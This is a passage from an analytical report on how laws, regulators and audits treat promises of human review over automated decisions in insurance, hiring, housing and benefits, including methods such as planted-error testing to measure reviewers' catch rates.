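California's privacy regulator has written one of the most specific definitions of human involvement. Its rules cover technology that replaces human decision-making, or substantially replaces it, in significant decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans, education and health care. A business avoids the rules if a person meets all three of these conditions:

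- The person knows how to interpret the technology's output and use it to make the decision.
- The person reviews and analyses the output and any other relevant information.
- The person has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

A manager who signs off on a list of rejected tenants without opening their applications would fail the second condition, even with full authority to accept them. The business would then have to notify people in advance, explain the technology to those who ask and, in many cases, let them opt out. In some cases, it can replace the opt-out with an appeal to a qualified human reviewer who can overturn the decision.

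The definition covers skill, information and authority, but it sets no minimum time for a review and does not require evidence that reviewers catch errors. Green's criticism of "meaningful" review therefore still partly applies, because a business could stay outside the rules even if its managers missed most of the software's mistakes.

California's civil rights regulator chose a broader definition for employment. Its rules, in force since October 2025, apply anti-discrimination law to systems that make decisions or help people make them, so an employer accused of using a discriminatory tool cannot defend itself by saying that a manager made the final decision.

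### Laws that require a doctor

SB 1120, which California's governor signed in 2024, is stricter because it requires human review instead of rewarding organisations that claim it. Health insurers covered by the law may use AI, but software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor or another qualified clinician may decide whether care is medically necessary. The clinician must be competent to evaluate the specific medical issues and must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances.

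These details fill several of the gaps in the insurers' 2025 pledge. The law specifies what the clinician must consider and makes it difficult for a dermatologist to judge heart surgery. It also requires insurers to let state regulators inspect their tools. A doctor who signed 50 refusals in ten seconds could not have met the law's requirements for review. But like the pledge, the law sets no minimum review time, and a clinician who opens each file briefly would be much harder to catch.

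Other states have passed similar laws with different wording. Texas prohibits automated systems from making a refusal "wholly or partly". Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to individually review refusals based on medical necessity and exercise independent judgement, without relying solely on a recommendation from any other source. Arizona's wording comes closest to describing automation bias, but an investigator would struggle to prove what a director had relied on.

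State insurance laws also don't protect a large group of patients. Most American workers with health coverage through their jobs are in plans that the employer funds itself, and federal law largely keeps states from regulating these plans. For those patients, a promise that a doctor will decide may be enforceable only as a term of the plan, as in the lawsuit against Cigna.

### How employers can avoid New York City's audits

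New York City's Local Law 144 shows how easily a claim of human discretion can weaken a rule. The law requires employers who use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor test those tools for bias every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool.

The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The city's consumer protection department interpreted this narrowly. A tool is covered if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, including by a person.

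Suppose an employer gives a software score 40 per cent of the weight, and an interview and a written test 30 per cent each. The software needs an audit because its score counts for more than the interview or the test. If the employer gives all three equal weight, the software no longer needs an audit, although its score still decides between candidates who do equally well in the interview and test. An employer who says that recruiters consider the score along with everything else can also conclude that the law does not apply. Unlike Uber, the employer does not have to prove this unless the city investigates.

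This makes the law hard to enforce. Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had published an audit and 13 the required notice. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because an employer that uses no covered tool does not have to publish anything. Some may have used no software, while others may have decided privately that their recruiters had enough discretion for the law not to apply.

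The city did little to check whether companies complied. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported that the department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. They also noted that the department relied mainly on complaints. Candidates are unlikely to complain about a tool if nobody told them the employer had used it.

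New York's law would be harder to avoid if it covered every tool whose score a recruiter sees, roughly as California's employment rules do. But employers would then have to pay for audits of tools that barely affect their decisions. New York could instead keep its exemption and require employers to document how they use the scores. This would put the burden of proof on employers, who have the evidence.

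### Punishing the false promise

Most of these laws penalise a missing safeguard, while consumer protection law covers untrue claims that the safeguard exists. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against a business whose claim is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the business intended to deceive anyone, and a business must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it.

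A promise that a person reviews every decision could meet this definition. The promise might lead people to choose a lender or decide not to challenge a refusal. If the lender's reviewers only clicked a button, the FTC could argue that a reasonable customer would understand "review" to mean more. The judge in the Cigna case took a similar view of the plan's promise that a medical director would decide.

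In 2014 the FTC brought a case over a promise of review in another field. TRUSTe sold seals that websites displayed to show that they followed good privacy practices, and it told the public that it rechecked every company annually. The FTC alleged that TRUSTe had skipped this check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. The company agreed to pay $200,000 and to stop misrepresenting its reviews. The case was straightforward because TRUSTe had promised a specific annual check, which it either had or hadn't done. A vaguer promise, such as "subject to human oversight," would be much harder to disprove.

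The FTC appears never to have brought a case against a company for falsely promising human review of automated decisions about people. In the best-known American cases about hidden human work, companies instead exaggerated their automation to impress investors.

In January 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, settled with Presto Automation. The company had claimed that its AI product for drive-through restaurants eliminated human order-taking, but people had to help with the vast majority of orders. Three months later, the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate. They alleged that he had raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases, when workers in the Philippines and elsewhere were completing them by hand.

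Securities law could also apply to companies that falsely claim that people review their automated decisions. For instance, an insurer might tell shareholders that doctors examine every refusal, and its shares might fall when a lawsuit reveals that they don't. Shareholders could sue if the statement was specific, important to investors and knowingly or recklessly false. Courts tend to dismiss general statements such as "we are committed to human oversight" as too vague for an investor to rely on. A successful suit would compensate shareholders for their losses but give nothing to the patients who were refused treatment.

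Consumer regulators have the least power over some of the organisations whose promises of human review matter most. The FTC has little power over insurance where states already regulate it, and consumer law generally does not cover a government office that decides on benefits. In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able since April 2025 to fine businesses up to 10 per cent of their worldwide turnover for misleading consumers, but this power generally does not extend to a welfare department, because it is not selling anything. Someone claiming benefits would have to rely on data protection law or challenge the decision in court.

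Even a regulator with the power to investigate needs a reason to do so. The FTC could easily count TRUSTe's missed checks once it had the records, and Cigna's internal figures became public because someone gave them to journalists. Consumer law doesn't require a company to publish the fact that its reviewers approve nearly everything in a few seconds, so the first evidence of a false promise will often have to come from an employee or a lawsuit about something else.

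## How human review can be measured, disclosed and audited

An organisation can show what its reviewers do without waiting for a lawsuit. Its computers probably already record who opened a file, for how long and what they decided. Those records can prove that a promise of human review is false, but to prove that it is true, the organisation also has to find out how many wrong decisions its reviewers missed.

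### Hours, minutes and evidence

Comparing reviewer hours with the caseload shows whether an office could have reviewed every case properly, but not whether it did. A headcount is also easy to inflate. TikTok's trust and safety staff, for example, included people who labelled data for AI systems. A better figure would be the hours people spent on individual cases, with outside contractors listed separately.

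Time spent per case has similar limits as a measure. Cigna's average of 1.2 seconds was damning because nobody can read a medical file that fast, but an average of ten minutes would not have proved that doctors read carefully. An average can also hide thousands of very short reviews, so an organisation should publish the median and the share of reviews that were too short for the reviewer to have read the file. Reviewers who know managers are timing them may leave files open while they do something else.

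Access logs can show whether a reviewer opened the applicant's documents or looked only at the software's summary. An office could defeat this check by having the system open every document automatically. Hiding the software's recommendation in a random sample of cases would provide a check that is harder to cheat. Suppose the software recommends refusing 400 applications, and the office shows reviewers the recommendation for a random half. If reviewers refuse 95 per cent when they see the recommendation and 60 per cent when they don't, the recommendation is clearly swaying them. The comparison can't show which reviewers were right, but it shows that many weren't reaching their own view.

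Reviewers also need the power to change the result. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) use the mathematics of computation to classify systems by what the person's answer can affect. In "trivial monitoring", the person can only let the machine continue or stop it, like a driver who can accept or reject a single route. In "endpoint action", the person makes one real choice at the end, such as picking from several routes. In "involved interaction", the person and the machine pass the work back and forth. Chiodo and colleagues warn that it is hard to prove that the person's involvement is real, since the machine may ignore their answers or even reverse them. Auditors should therefore trace a sample of overrides through to the letters applicants received.

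### Why the override rate is not enough

Campaigners and journalists most often ask for the override rate, which is how often reviewers disagree with the software. Organisations can calculate it easily, but it does not measure how often the reviewers are right to disagree.

Suppose software makes 10,000 recommendations, of which 400 are wrong, and reviewers override 200 of them. Each decision is yes or no, so an override corrects a wrong recommendation but turns a correct one into an error. The table compares reviewers who override only wrong recommendations with reviewers who override 200 at random.

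| | Override rate | Errors corrected | Correct results spoiled | Wrong results at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0% | 0 | 0 | 400 |
| Reviewers override only wrong recommendations | 2% | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Reviewers override at random | 2% | about 8 | about 192 | about 584 |

Suppose two groups of reviewers each check 10,000 recommendations, 4 per cent of which are wrong, and each group overrides 200, an override rate of 2 per cent. The group that overrides only wrong recommendations halves the number of wrong results, from 400 to 200. The group that overrides at random corrects about 8 errors but introduces about 192, which raises the number of wrong results by almost half. Review reduces the total number of errors only if more than half of the overrides are correct.

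The override rate can still expose poor review if somebody knows roughly how often the software is wrong. Reviewers can't correct more errors than the number of recommendations they change, so

highest possible catch rate = override rate ÷ share of recommendations that are wrong

In the example, the highest possible catch rate is 2 ÷ 4, or 50 per cent. Polish employment advisers reportedly changed 0.58 per cent of profiles. If 5 per cent of the profiles were wrong, the advisers corrected at most 12 per cent of the mistakes, even if every change they made was right. If only 0.5 per cent were wrong, they could have corrected every mistake.

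Managers can push the override rate up or down. A quota of overrides would make reviewers look independent, but reviewers could meet it by changing decisions that hardly matter. Managers can also lower the rate by making it tedious to disagree with the tool. Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* alleges that the Home Office's tools contain "design nudges" that affect what caseworkers decide. If an interface discourages overrides, a low override rate would partly reflect that design as well as reviewers' judgment.

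Reversals on appeal are a useful measure because somebody has looked at the case again. But they reveal little about refusals that nobody appealed, as the dispute over nH Predict showed, and nothing about wrong approvals, which applicants have no reason to contest. An organisation can also improve its figures by making appeals harder, or by settling the strongest complaints before they become formal appeals.

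### Planting known errors

The most direct way to measure the catch rate is to give reviewers wrong recommendations on purpose. Airports already test X-ray screeners this way. Software adds a fake weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag, then reveals that it was fake after the operator has responded. The airport learns how many of the fake threats its staff noticed during ordinary work.

A housing office could do something similar. Experienced officials would take closed applications on which they agreed about the right answer, change the identifying details, and attach a wrong recommendation. The computer system would slip these files into the queue at random, record each reviewer's decision, and remove the file before anybody sent a letter.

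The office should also plant files with correct recommendations. Otherwise, reviewers could get a perfect catch rate by overriding everything, which in the earlier example would correct all 400 errors but also reverse 9,600 correct decisions.

Suppose the office plants 200 errors and its reviewers catch 30. The catch rate is 15 per cent, but another 200 files might have given a slightly different result. The usual formula for a 95 per cent interval is

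catch rate ± 1.96 × √(catch rate × (1 − catch rate) ÷ number of planted errors)

With a catch rate of 15 per cent and 200 planted errors, the margin is about 5 percentage points, so the interval runs from roughly 10 to 20 per cent. If the planted errors resemble the real ones, reviewers would correct about 60 of the 400 wrong recommendations in the earlier example (the range is roughly 40 to 80) and miss about 340.

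Smaller tests are much less informative. Three catches out of 20 is also 15 per cent, but the interval would run from about 5 to 36 per cent. The formula assumes that the results are independent. If two reviewers handled all 200 files, the result might mostly reflect those two people, and the true uncertainty about the whole team would be larger.

Planted errors are useful because real ones are scarce. If 4 per cent of recommendations are wrong, an office would have to re-examine about 5,000 files to find 200 errors. At 9.8 minutes a file, the time available in the earlier example of a fully staffed office, this would take more than 800 hours. Reviewing 200 planted errors would take only 33 hours. Creating them might take another 400 hours, if each convincing file needs two hours of work, but the office could reuse some of them with different reviewers. Planting an equal number of correct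 recommendations would add to the work, though these could be drawn from closed cases with fewer changes.

The weakness of this method is that somebody has to choose which errors to plant. If the software usually goes wrong over irregular incomes but the office plants mistyped dates of birth, reviewers could catch most of the planted errors and still miss the software's usual ones. An office that wanted a good score could also plant obvious mistakes. Offices should plant the kinds of error that appeals have exposed. Independent officials should still re-examine a modest random sample of real decisions, without seeing the software's recommendation, to look for errors nobody thought to plant.

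The test also raises ethical problems. A planted refusal must never reach a real person, and reviewers who spend time on false files have less for real applicants, so the office may need extra staff during the test. Old applications contain private information, which the office has to disguise. The test deceives the reviewers, but the office can reduce this problem by telling them that some files contain planted errors, but not which ones.

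Managers might also use the results to punish individual reviewers. A reviewer who catches few errors may have been careless, or may have had only two minutes for each file. Punishing the reviewer for the lack of time would create the kind of moral crumple zone that Elish describes. Publishing results for the whole office would be fairer, and applicants need those results to judge the promise of human review.

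Reviewers will probably work differently if they know about the test. If the office announces a test week, they may read more carefully that week and managers may bring in more staff, so the result would overstate the usual catch rate. Planting a few errors throughout the year avoids this problem and gives reviewers a reason to stay alert, because they never know when a test is coming. The measured catch rate would then be reasonably accurate for as long as the tests continued. Reviewers may still learn to recognise false files by some small sign, such as an address that doesn't exist.

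### What governments disclose

Most governments publish far less than this. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) reports that only 18 per cent of countries require their governments to disclose the algorithmic systems they use, the lowest score for any indicator in the index. The public lists that do exist seldom help an applicant challenge a decision. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) compares 8,368 records from registers and inventories covering 72 countries. Only the US federal inventory had a field for appeals, and only the French and American ones had a question about external evaluation.

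Agencies do not always provide the information they are asked for. The US inventory covered 21 of the 23 kinds of information that Das and Guha looked for, more than any other inventory, but agencies filled in only 55 per cent of its fields on average. British agencies filled in nearly all of their form, which covered fewer kinds of information.

That British form is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), which central government departments have had to use since February 2024. It covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly. Departments were slow to begin, and in March 2024 Public Law Project's *ATRS joint letter* (2024) complained that they had released only seven records. The number had passed 50 by May 2025, according to the UK government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS)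 mandatory across government* (2025), and Das and Guha counted 133 in the summer of 2026.

The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023, since updated) requires a record to describe how people use the tool. The guidance calls for details of what information the tool gives staff, what people decide or review, how often the organisation uses the tool, what training staff receive and how the public can appeal. It suggests about 150 words for all of this.

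To show departments what a good record looks like, the government's guidance includes an invented one for a council that uses software to allocate about 3,000 school places a year. In the example, the admissions team "sense checks" the allocations, and officers can override them. The council counts overrides and successful appeals, but the record omits both counts, as well as how many officers do the checking and how long they take. A parent reading it couldn't tell whether anyone had given their child's allocation more than a glance.

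One real record concerns the software that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses to check requests for advances, which are early payments to people who have just claimed Universal Credit. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* explains that the tool lets the department concentrate on "reviewing and verifying UC Advances assessed to have the highest risk of fraud". The department paid 1.4 million advances to new claimants in 2024–25. Its detailed description of the tool leaves out:

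- how many requests the software flags and how many officials review them
- how long an official spends on each request
- whether the official sees why the software flagged it
- how often officials clear a flagged request
- how many wrong flags they fail to notice

Other parts of an ATRS record describe the officials' role in words, but the guidance asks for almost none of these figures.

DWP has told Parliament that it is committed to "meaningful human input". In the same answer, on Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* page, it reported that the software was about three times better than a control group at identifying high-risk advances. That figure does not measure how well officials review the requests the software flags.

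*Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) describes the ATRS register as self-declared, with no external verification and no formal penalty for failing to publish. Each organisation also decides when a tool has changed enough to need a new record. In 2022 two English police forces published a record of a tool for assessing the risk of domestic abuse and promised to add an impact assessment before they used it. By 2025 they had not added the assessment or updated the record, and the public could learn only from other sources that the forces had put the tool on hold.

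Other watchdogs can still rely on an unverified record. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA, 2026), which protects the rights of European citizens living in the UK, examined the advances model and listed the existence of an ATRS record among the assurances it had drawn on, although this showed only that DWP had filled in the form. The IMA also had better evidence, including a National Audit Office report on DWP's accounts that had assessed the use of machine learning.

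### Canada's directive

Canada requires more of its agencies before they launch a system. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies even when an officer makes the final decision, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. An agency therefore can't avoid the rules by adding a reviewer, which is possible under some European and American laws.

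The agency must complete a questionnaire called an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results before it uses the system. The answers place the system on one of four levels, and a higher level can mean more human involvement in decisions and stricter peer review. Systems at levels 2 to 4 must undergo peer review, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, but the agency selects the reviewers.

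These checks happen mostly before launch, so they can't show whether the officers still have enough time a year later. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires agencies to update the assessment on a schedule and whenever a system's functionality or scope changes. But dismissing half the reviewers wouldn't change the software's functionality and might not change its scope. Agencies must also report publicly on how effective and efficient their systems are, which could include a catch rate. The Government of Canada's undated page *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making* lists guidance on this reporting as "upcoming".

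Compliance with the duty to publish assessments looks poor. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 303 automated tools, of which only 4 per cent had a publicly available government assessment. Some of those tools may not have needed one, since the directive covers only systems involved in administrative decisions about clients.

Das and colleagues also read all 409 entries in the federal AI register that Canada launched in November 2025. Agencies described what their software could do and how much time it would save, but rarely how they trained staff to interpret the results or notice failures. For example, the border agency flags high-risk travellers and goods with a program called Fuzzy Search, which draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register. The agency wrote in its entry that the data are "properly indexed, identified,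 scored, and ranked", but it wrote almost nothing about what officers do with a flag, so a traveller can't tell whether a flag is one piece of advice among many or leads automatically to a search.

The register has no dedicated field for human review. About 86 per cent of its systems are for government employees, so many entries may not involve decisions about individuals. But it has no entry under the name Chinook, a tool that immigration officials have used to process visa applications.

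### What American insurers have to publish

American insurers have to publish figures, while British and Canadian agencies mostly publish descriptions. Under a 2024 federal rule, insurers in several public programmes and in the federal marketplace for individual insurance had to post data on prior authorisation by 31 March 2026. *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), from the health policy research organisation KFF, collected the results for 14 large insurers that cover about 71 million people in these plans. In the table, Medicaid is the public insurance programme for people with low incomes.

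| Standard requests in 2025 | Medicare Advantage | Medicaid managed care | Federal marketplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 12% | 14% | 18% |
| Appealed refusals that were reversed | 67% | 47% | 43% |
| Median time to a decision | 1 day | 1 day | 0.9 days |

These figures allow comparisons that patients could not have made on their own. In Medicare Advantage, Elevance refused 5 per cent of standard requests and UnitedHealth refused 17 per cent. But none of the required figures concerns the reviewers. The time to a decision is counted from when the insurer receives a request, so a decision recorded as taking 24 hours could include only one minute of review by a doctor.

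Insurers also have to publish percentages but not the numbers behind them. An insurer that reports reversing 0 per cent of refusals on appeal may have rejected every appeal or received none. A high reversal rate is ambiguous too, since some appeals may succeed only because the doctor has sent a missing document. Medicare Advantage insurers may also be more careful at the appeal stage, and so reverse more refusals, because an independent body automatically reviews any refusal they uphold.

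The government has proposed a rule that would require disclosure of the missing numbers. A bill in Congress would come closer to measuring human review by making Medicare Advantage insurers report how many requests they approved or refused using technology such as AI. Even then, an insurer could have a doctor sign each refusal and argue, as Cigna did, that the doctor had made the decision. None of these requirements would apply to employer-funded plans, and there are no public data on prior authorisation in those plans.

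Massachusetts shows how a regulator can use more detailed data. In 2025 it ordered insurers to submit prior authorisation data for each type of service, including the raw numbers. It then banned prior authorisation for many in-network services, including some that insurers had nearly always approved. Removing the review in those cases may help patients more than improving it would.

| Scheme | What it requires about human review | Who checks |
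|---|---|---|
| UK transparency standard | A short description of what people decide, their training and how to appeal | Officials comment on drafts, but nobody outside government verifies them |
| Canada's directive | Human involvement that can increase with the system's impact, a published assessment and public reporting on effectiveness | Peer reviewers selected by the department, for levels 2 to 4 |
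| US prior authorisation rule | Refusal rates, reversals on appeal and time to a decision, but nothing about the reviewers | Insurers calculate and post their own figures |

All three schemes rely heavily on organisations to describe themselves accurately, and even honest organisations may fail to do so. Many of the employers in the ICO's recruitment inquiry would presumably have given a sincere but wrong description of their recruiters' role on any form that asked about it. The inquiry involved more than 30 employers, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*, so it doesn't show how common such mistakes are among all British employers.

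The ICO also said that employers who provide meaningful human involvement should apply it consistently to every candidate at the same stage of hiring. Otherwise, an employer could have recruiters read some applications carefully, let software reject the rest, and publish impressive figures about the ones the recruiters read.

### A promise that outsiders could check

A promise can be checked only if the organisation states what would count as breaking it. The housing office from the earlier example, which has 70 reviewers for 60,000 applications a month, could publish the following commitments with its promise. The thresholds are only illustrations.

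| Part of the promise | What the housing office would commit to |
|---|---|
| Scope | A person reviews every application before the office sends a decision, including applications that the software considers simple |
| Staffing | Each month the office publishes the number of applications and the hours that staff and contractors spent reviewing them |
| Time | The average review takes at least eight minutes, and the office publishes the median and the share that took less than three |
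| Authority | Reviewers see the applicant's documents and can change any decision without a manager's permission |
| Published results | The office publishes the override rate, the catch rate for planted errors, the share of correct recommendations that reviewers spoiled, and the numbers of appeals and reversals |
| Outside access | An independent auditor can choose files, read the logs, plant errors and trace overrides to the final letter |
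| Correction | If reviews average less than eight minutes for a month, or the catch rate falls below 70 per cent, the office changes its public statement within two weeks and informs the applicants affected |

The office should set the minimum review time after watching how long competent reviewers need, and the minimum catch rate according to the harm a missed error does. It should also allow for chance. With 200 planted errors, reviewers would have to catch about 153 before the office could be reasonably confident that their true catch rate was above 70 per cent.

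The auditor's independence matters most for the measures that are easiest to manipulate. An office that plants errors to test its own reviewers can make them obvious, and one that selects the files to be audited can choose those that were reviewed carefully. The auditor would need access to private information, under a duty of confidentiality, but could publish totals without identifying any applicant or reviewer.

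Some agencies will object that publishing so much would help fraudsters. This is a fair reason to withhold what makes the software flag an application, but a much weaker reason to withhold the number of reviewers or their catch rate. Publishing a very low catch rate might, however, encourage fraud. The British guidance advises that information about a tool's role in the wider decision may be safe to release even when technical details are not.

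The burden of testing is a more serious objection, particularly for small councils. A council that decides 500 applications a year would struggle to plant 200 errors without overwhelming its only reviewer. Several councils that use the same software could share a set of test files and an auditor, and publish a combined catch rate alongside each council's own review hours and caseload. A council that couldn't manage even this could promise less, for instance that an official will reconsider any refusal on request.

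The duty to correct the statement would have prevented the quiet change in the earlier example. After the housing office cut its team to 14, the average review time would have fallen well below the published minimum. Within two weeks of the first month's figures, the office would have had to either find more reviewers or tell applicants that it no longer reviewed every case properly.
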